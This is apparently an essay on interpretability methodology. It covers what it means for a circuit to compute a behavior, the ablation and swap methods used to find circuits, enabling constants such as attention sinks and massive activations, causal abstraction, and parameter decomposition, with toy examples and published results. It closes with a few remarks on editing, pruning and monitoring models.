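Assigning every value the same probability still requires choosing which values to list, and nothing about the unit makes one list more correct than another. If $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 3, it provides as much information as $s$. If $c$ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, it provides 0.56 bits and $s$ provides only 0.31.

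Weber suggests restricting the interventions instead. In Farrell's summary, an intervention is biologically normal if it could also result from natural processes, such as a spontaneous mutation, and the organism or cell can survive it. The nearest equivalent for a network would allow only values that a component takes on real inputs. Zeroing a massive activation would meet neither condition, because the activation is never zero on real inputs and the model often stops producing sensible text. Janella Baxter objects that geneticists learn a great deal from interventions that are far from normal. Researchers can likewise learn from zero ablation that a model depends on a component, even if no ordinary input ever changes it.

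The experimenter has less freedom with a neural network than with the flies. The network computes the value of every component from its inputs, so the experimenter can't separately make $c$ 0 half the time without overriding it. A claim about behavior is also usually about a particular set of inputs. If the claim is that certain heads complete names in sentences like the Mary-and-John examples, those sentences are the relevant population. Northcott's objection still applies to the choice of sentences. For example, the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 looked more like an enabling component in name completion but carried information in factual recall.

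Biology has the same difficulty with populations. Farrell uses the example of phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in food. Among people with the disease, small differences in how much phenylalanine they eat produce small differences in the severity of their symptoms, while particular mutations are only loosely related to severity. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, yet doctors and biologists call the disease genetic. The choice of population may explain part of this. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, so in the general public a mutation separates people who are ill from those who aren't. Patients all have a mutation, so differences in severity among them depend more on diet.

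Farrell concludes instead that scientists' aims and the causes they select depend on each other. Lauren Ross had argued that interests set the aim, such as controlling a disease, and that which causes serve that aim is then a matter of fact. Farrell replies that scientists choose aims partly because they already have tools for a certain kind of cause. Geneticists have excellent tools for manipulating genes, so they produce many successful explanations that cite genes, and philosophers who survey those explanations get a biased sample. Interpretability research could have a similar bias. Researchers who search for circuits only by swapping components' outputs between inputs will find the components whose outputs vary and miss any others that the behavior needs.

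### Objections to information measures

Information measures ignore the size of an effect. Suppose $c$ is 3 or 3.001 with equal probability. The output $h$ is then 0 or 0.001 when $s$ is 0, and 2 or 2.001 when $s$ is 2. The exact output determines both $s$ and $c$, so each provides a full bit, even though the variation in $c$ never changes an answer. This would be a serious problem in a real network, where almost every component varies a little.

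Defining the effect as the behavior of interest fixes this. If the effect is the network's yes-or-no answer instead of the exact value of $h$, $s$ still provides 1 bit and $c$ provides 0. Franklin-Hall makes a similar observation about ordinary explanations, which mention how much oxygen was present but not which molecules burned. But the experimenter must then also choose the effect, and a coarse choice can hide influence. For example, if the effect is only the model's top answer, a component that changes the model's confidence but not that answer would score zero.

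Causes that work only in combination pose a harder problem. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if exactly one of two signals is on, and each signal is on half the time. Setting only one signal provides no information about the output, which is still 1 half the time, but the two signals together determine it completely. An experimenter can instead hold the second signal fixed while varying the first, as Ay and Polani's measure allows, and the first signal then provides one full bit of information about the output. The result then depends on which variables the experimenter holds fixed.

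*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that information flow and several other measures violate reasonable requirements for causal strength, even in networks of three or fewer variables. It proposes measuring a connection's strength by feeding its receiving end an independent draw from the sender's usual distribution and calculating how far the distribution over all the variables moves. This procedure closely resembles a random swap. In the two-signal example, each connection has a strength of 1 bit. In the toy network with $c$ at 0 or 3 equally often, each has a strength of 0.5 bits, instead of 0.311.

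The measures give different amounts, but both give zero for a true constant, such as $c$ when it is always 3, even though the network would fail without it.

Interventions can also give a different result from the constant test when a network has a backup. In the earlier example with two copies of a signal and $h = \max(s_1, s_2)$, fixing $s_1$ at 1 did no harm because $s_2$ still determined the answer. But when $s_1$ is set at random to 0 or 2, its value provides 0.311 bits about $h$. The two copies normally match, but the random intervention can make them differ, and when $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 0 the network wrongly outputs yes. So $s_1$ can control the answer even though the network works with $s_1$ held constant. A positive score under interventions therefore doesn't prove that a component is a carrying one, meaning one that no constant could replace.

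## What it means to say that a circuit computes a behavior

Papers on circuits often conclude that a set of components "computes" a behavior. The word can cover four different claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The examples come from the toy network in the first section, $h = \max(0,\ s + c - 3)$.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior requires the part | The network needs $c$ | Removing the part breaks the behavior |
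| The part carries a relevant variable | $s$ carries the signal | No constant can replace the part, and a swap moves the answer to the one that the donor's value implies |
| The part transforms one variable into another | The unit turns $s$ and $c$ into $h$ | Changing only the incoming variable changes the outgoing one as the claim predicts |
| The circuit implements a stated algorithm | The network adds, subtracts 3, then cuts off negative values | Swaps at each intermediate step give the answers that the algorithm predicts |

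*Through the Looking Glass* describes a neuron that a prediction requires for no obvious reason. A small model continued "a second Brexit referendum is looking more and more" with "likely". One of the neurons it needed responds to words such as "more" and "very", which makes sense because the prompt contains "more". Another responds to past-tense verbs and mostly promotes word fragments such as "es" and "ing". "Likely" ranks below 3,000th among the tokens this second neuron promotes, yet removing the neuron changes the prediction.

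A part can also carry a variable without transforming it. In the base-conversion networks from the first section, one token passed on the digit position, and the answer positions did the remaining computation. To show that a part transforms a variable, an experimenter has to test enough input values to rule out other formulas. If $s$ is always 0 or 2, copying $s$ and halving its square give the same outputs. They differ at $s = 1$, where the unit outputs 1 and halving the square gives 0.5.

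The unit's formula also depends on $c$. If $c$ were always 2, the unit would compute $\max(0, s - 1)$ instead of copying $s$. The constant $c$ carries no information about the input, but it helps determine which function of the input the unit computes. Most of the disagreement about constants in circuits comes from this.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a stated algorithm. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it treats a swap as an intervention in a causal model, called an interchange intervention. The experimenter matches each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's state, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network.

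Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by first computing $p = a + b$ and then $p + c$. The recipient input is 1, 2, 3 and the donor input is 4, 5, 6. Running the algorithm on the recipient input with the donor's $p$, which is 9, gives $9 + 3 = 12$, while the recipient's own answer is 6 and the donor's is 15. If the network also outputs 12 when the part matched to $p$ is given its value from the donor run, and its output matches the algorithm's for many other pairs, this is fairly strong evidence that the part plays the role of $p$.

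The choice of matching can make the test succeed even when the tested layer doesn't do the computation. Suppose that layer only stores $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a later layer does all the adding. The experimenter can still describe the stored state $(a, b, c)$ in different coordinates, as $(a+b,\ b,\ c)$. For the recipient, these are $(3, 2, 3)$. Replacing the first coordinate with the donor's 9 gives $(9, 2, 3)$, which translates back to $a = 7$, $b = 2$ and $c = 3$. The later layer adds these and outputs 12, so the test succeeds even though the experimenter's change of coordinates, not the tested layer, added $a$ and $b$.

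That example needed only a linear change of coordinates. A more flexible change can itself perform much more of the algorithm's computation. In 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the matching can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also got perfect interchange scores for the name-completion task using language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Passing an interchange test is therefore little evidence that a network implements an algorithm unless the matching is restricted. Sensible checks include choosing a simple matching, testing it on new inputs, and repeating the search on an untrained network.

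Even with restrictions, the result may not be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different circuits and algorithms all passed the usual tests.

Interchange tests also miss enabling components. Everything the experimenter doesn't swap keeps running as normal, so the constants stay in place without appearing in the algorithm.

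### How the ablation method decides what a circuit contains

Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its components and replacing the outputs of all the others. The choice of replacement affects which components the circuit must include. Suppose we look for the smallest set of components in the toy network that keeps every answer right. The network also has $e$, the copy of $s$ that feeds into nothing.

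| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|
| Zero | $s$ and $c$ |
| Mean | $s$ |
| Output on a random other input | $s$ |
| The least harmful constant | $s$ |

With zero ablation, the circuit has to include $c$. The other methods leave it out because they supply the value 3 from outside the circuit. A diagram of the mean-ablation circuit would show only $s$ feeding into the unit. Someone who built a network from that diagram would get $\max(0, s - 3)$, which is always 0.

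The 2022 name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small has this kind of gap. Wang and colleagues kept 26 attention heads and replaced the outputs of the other 118 with averages. Those averages preserved information about grammar (see the first section), presumably including that a name should come next. The feed-forward blocks ran as usual, including the first one, which helps create GPT-2's attention sink. Some of the 26 heads probably depend on that sink when their function doesn't apply to the input.

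Their measure of success also misses anything that raises the scores of the right name and the repeated name equally, because it uses only the difference between the two scores. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

This was reasonable, since the aim was to isolate the part of the model that picks between names. But readers who see only the diagram of 26 heads can easily mistake it for everything the model needs to produce the behavior.

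### Keeping only the circuit

The September 2026 experiment from *Through the Looking Glass*, already mentioned in the section on swaps, also tested removal and replacement with the mean. The model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, but without biases. The paper identified the components that contributed most to each prediction, then either removed them or kept only them:

| Replacement | Removing the circuit changes the prediction | Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction |
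|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Output on another input | 75% | 3% |

The replacement hardly affects the removal test, but it changes the result of the keep-only test by a factor of about ten. The paper attributes this to components outside the circuit that lower the predicted token's score. In this model, the opposing contributions are typically twenty times as large as the net result. Without them, the right token can score higher than in the intact model.

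Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the correct token's margin over its closest rival and the other components subtract 2, for a margin of 1. Replacing the other components' outputs also deprives the circuit of some of its inputs, so suppose its contribution falls to 1.5 whether the replacements are zeros or means. With zeros, the margin is 1.5 and the model still predicts the correct token, but with means that still subtract 2, the margin is −0.5 and it doesn't.

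The 33% therefore overstates how sufficient the circuit is, while the 3% may understate it because outputs from another input can actively promote that input's answer. Neither number measures what the identified components do when the rest of the model behaves normally.

The same paper searched for much smaller sets that could produce a prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. The median set had 8 of the model's 46,080 components, counting single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Sets of 8 random components never worked. (For 12% of predictions the model gave the right token with nothing kept at all, and the paper excluded these.)

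The mechanism looks this small partly because the zeroing applied to only one position. The model ran normally on the rest of the text, so any attention channels among the 8 could still read from a working attention sink and from everything the model had computed about earlier words. The set also isn't unique. When the search started from random components, it usually found another set that worked, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common.

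Another replacement was designed to keep the model closer to its normal states. It replaces the removed components with a fixed linear function of what the layer receives, which accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream. The median set then had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros, so the small sets don't depend on zeroing. But the function's output varies with the input and can carry information. It predicted the right token by itself a quarter of the time, and those cases were also excluded.

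### Circuits that recur across examples and tasks

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, one would expect it to use mostly the same parts on every example, and different parts from those used on unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measured both. They found a circuit $C_i$ for each of 1,000 examples of a task and let the task's circuit $S$ be the components that occurred in at least half of them. Their measure of consistency is

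$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Their measure of specificity is the gap mentioned in the first section: how much more accuracy a task loses from zeroing its own circuit than from zeroing another task's. They used two methods for finding circuits, called EAP-IG and RelP, both of which estimate from gradients what swapping a component would do.

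| Circuit made of | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components are consistent but barely specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. Changing the method altered the component circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

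A component that recurs in every example may handle something the examples have in common, which isn't necessarily what determines the answer. For example, Li and Subramani removed from Gemma-2-2B the 256 sparse features that most name-completion examples shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed the top tenth of the features for each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. Combining circuits over many examples can therefore favor whatever is constant across the task.

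Components shared by several tasks aren't necessarily enabling, because they can carry different information for each task. Of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in one Llama model, 14 were feed-forward blocks, and the two heads other than the attention sink attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The damage was also about as large when Li and Subramani replaced circuits with averages over altered prompts from the task being tested. Those averages preserve anything fixed within the task, so the model probably needs much of the shared output to vary from prompt to prompt. However, replacing many components at once could also do damage just by putting the model in an unusual state.

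Heads that attend to the previous token seem to be parts of this kind. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. The tasks were name completion, choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. Xu replaced groups of heads with their average output. These are the changes in accuracy for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in percentage points:

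| Task | Previous-token heads | Heads chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| Next in sequence | −57.6 | −1.7 |
| Person's city | −37.6 | −9.2 |
| Name completion | +26 | −18 |

Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on a shared substrate of previous-token attention. That rests on three tasks in one model, as Xu acknowledges, and name completion got better without these heads. Neither of the two ordinary models had the same pattern across tasks, though previous-token heads were the most important group for name completion in one and for recalling cities in the other. (Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails at name completion, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 study. The prompts or the scoring may differ.)

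If Xu is right, calling previous-token heads the circuit for continuing a sequence would still be misleading, because they may deliver the previous item without working out the next one. The evidence supports the claim that the task requires these heads. Because the experiment replaced their output with an average, it also suggests that the task needs that output to vary, but it doesn't show that the heads turn the previous item into the next one.

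Attention sinks also made Xu's search less reliable. In Pythia-1B, four of the five heads that seemed most relevant to the city task mainly attend to the first token, and replacing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Excluding sink heads produced a set that did support the task, but in OLMo-1B the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered. A head can be a sink most of the time and still do something useful for a task, so this label isn't enough to determine whether the head belongs in the circuit.

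Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training text. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but each set of connections also worked for the other tokens, and swapping internal states between the two kinds of input did not hurt performance. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a control, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference.

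They also found that a circuit test can supply missing parts by keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections in the diagram. Many studies do this, and it raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

The circuits so far consist of activations or of whole blocks. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and ask which pieces the network needs on a given input. They call this a piece's causal importance, and they define it by ablation. If piece $k$ has importance $g_k(x)$, between 0 and 1, then the network's output should stay the same when the matrix becomes

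$$W' = \sum_k m_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad \text{for every choice of } m_k \in [g_k(x),\ 1].$$

Here $u_k v_k^\top$ is the piece, a matrix built from two vectors, and $m_k$ is how much of it remains. A piece with importance 1 has to stay whole, while pieces with importance 0 can shrink by any amount and in any combination. A second network learns to predict these importance values, and training pushes them as low as possible.

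Shrinking the pieces toward zero tests what the model requires. In the toy network, the relevant pieces are the weight that brings in $s$ and the weight that brings in $c$. When $s$ is 0, the output is 0 however much either weight shrinks, so both have importance 0. When $s$ is 2, the unit computes $\max(0,\ 2m_s + 3m_c - 3)$, which equals 2 only if neither weight shrinks, so both have importance 1. The two weights therefore have the same importance on every input, and the importance of the weight for $c$ rises and falls with the signal even though $c$ never changes.

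Causal importance doesn't separate constants from signals, and it isn't meant to. A part that the model always needs counts as active on every input. The 2025 paper, for example, defines biases as one component that is always active.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied an improved version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, dividing its weights into about 10,000 working pieces. The model needs 205 of these on an average token, but it needs two of them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One of the two affects queries and the other affects keys, and together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed that attention.

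These two pieces show that something can always be needed without being idle background. They direct attention in much the same way on every text, while the content that the heads then fetch differs each time. An importance near 100% means that the model almost always needs a weight, but not necessarily that it needs the weight's contribution to vary. Fixing that contribution at its average would help test whether it does.

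Parameter decomposition also counts two parts as important if they can be removed together but not separately. In the toy network, $c$ adds 3 and the built-in threshold subtracts 3, so they cancel, and deleting both leaves $\max(0, s)$, which gives the same answers. An ordinary search for the smallest circuit could drop the pair, but parameter decomposition keeps both because its aim is to describe the network itself rather than a simpler one that behaves the same.

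So far the results only approximate the definition. With only the pieces of nonzero importance switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. An adversary that searched long enough could also find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal severely degraded the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard their diagrams as a full account of the computation, because the diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

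### Do constants belong to a computation?

The argument for including constants is that a circuit can't run without them, and that accounts of a network already include its weights and thresholds, which are also the same for every input. Massive activations play a similar role, which is why Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them implicit parameters. In the toy network, it would be odd to list the threshold of −3 as part of the mechanism but not the $c$ that cancels it.

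The argument against counting everything a behavior requires as part of its circuit is that people usually want to know why the model gave one answer and not another. A component with the same output in both cases can't explain the difference. Including such components also makes circuits less useful. Normalization and the attention sink would belong to nearly every circuit in the model, and listing them wouldn't show how addition differs from name completion.

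In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, developed with neuroscience in mind, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. It belongs if changing the part changes the behavior, and getting the system to perform the behavior changes what the part does. A person whose heart stops can't read, but the heart does much the same thing whether or not the person is reading, so it isn't part of the mechanism of reading.

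Applied to the toy network, with the input deciding what the network does, the test gives these results:

| | Changing it alters the answers | Changing the input alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal $s$ | Yes | Yes |
| Constant $c$ | Yes | No |
| Unused copy $e$ | No | Yes |
| Threshold of −3 | Yes | No |

Only $s$ passes the test. The test excludes $c$ for the same reason it excludes the heart, but it also excludes the threshold and would exclude every weight in the network. One could reply that the test applies only to parts that do something, and that weights only describe how those parts respond. The test would then not apply to weights, but it would be unclear whether it applies to a massive activation, which is an activation that behaves like a weight.

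The test's result also depends on which inputs one compares. A component may have the same output on all name-completion sentences but a different output on arithmetic problems. It fails the test if "changing the input" means using other names, but passes if it means switching from arithmetic to name completion. Causal specificity depends on the choice of population in the same way.

The most consistent policy is probably to treat an enabling component as a parameter. A description of the circuit would state the component's value and the inputs on which that value holds, but wouldn't present it as a step that processes information. Both sides can accept this, because the circuit then runs as described and the steps still explain why answers differ. Listing enabling components separately from the weights is also useful, because weights stay fixed during a run, while the network has to produce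 a massive activation or an attention sink again each time and may fail to do so on an unusual input.

### Rewriting a circuit claim

A typical overstatement of the 2022 result would be:

> GPT-2 small computes the indirect object with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

A more accurate version is longer:

On sentences built from a few templates, GPT-2 small keeps most of its preference for the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice when only 26 of its 144 attention heads run normally. The other 118 heads are fixed at their averages over similar sentences with three different names, while the feed-forward blocks run normally. The averages and the feed-forward blocks supply grammatical information and constants that the 26 heads may depend on.

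This version specifies what the circuit was tested on, what the rest of the model contributed and which contrast the circuit explains. Under this version, the heads are claimed to be nearly sufficient in that setting. Claims about what particular heads carry, such as the position of the repeated name, also need swaps, because in Quirke's results, swapping some heads that a model clearly needed did not transfer the information they seemed to hold.

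### Editing, pruning and monitoring

Someone who wants to edit a model should look for a part that carries the relevant variable, because changing an enabling component may well alter the target behavior but will also affect everything else that relies on the same constant. Editing general-purpose carriers causes a similar problem. Li and Subramani warn that editing whole weight matrices to change one fact may disturb other abilities that use the same matrices.

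Smaller parts may allow more precise edits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of one weight matrix that their model uses to predict emoticons, and edited that part so its output favored the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. However, they chose this example because it looked easy, and fine-tuning with LoRA still had an advantage.

The distinction helps with pruning, because one can delete an enabling component by adding its constant to a bias, as in the toy example, or by storing the constant elsewhere. Any stored constants still count toward the pruned model's size. If the 2022 circuit needs an average for each of the 118 replaced heads at each position, a 15-token sentence requires 1,770 stored vectors. The smaller model is also reliable only on the kind of input used to compute the averages.

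A monitor meant to detect what a model is doing should read components that carry that information, preferably after a swap has shown that the model uses it. It should cover more than one circuit, since the model may have other routes to the same answer. An enabling component is useless for this purpose because its value is nearly constant on ordinary text, whatever the model is doing. It could still serve as an alarm. If its value suddenly changes, the model is probably in a state that its developers haven't tested, and conclusions about its circuits may no longer apply.
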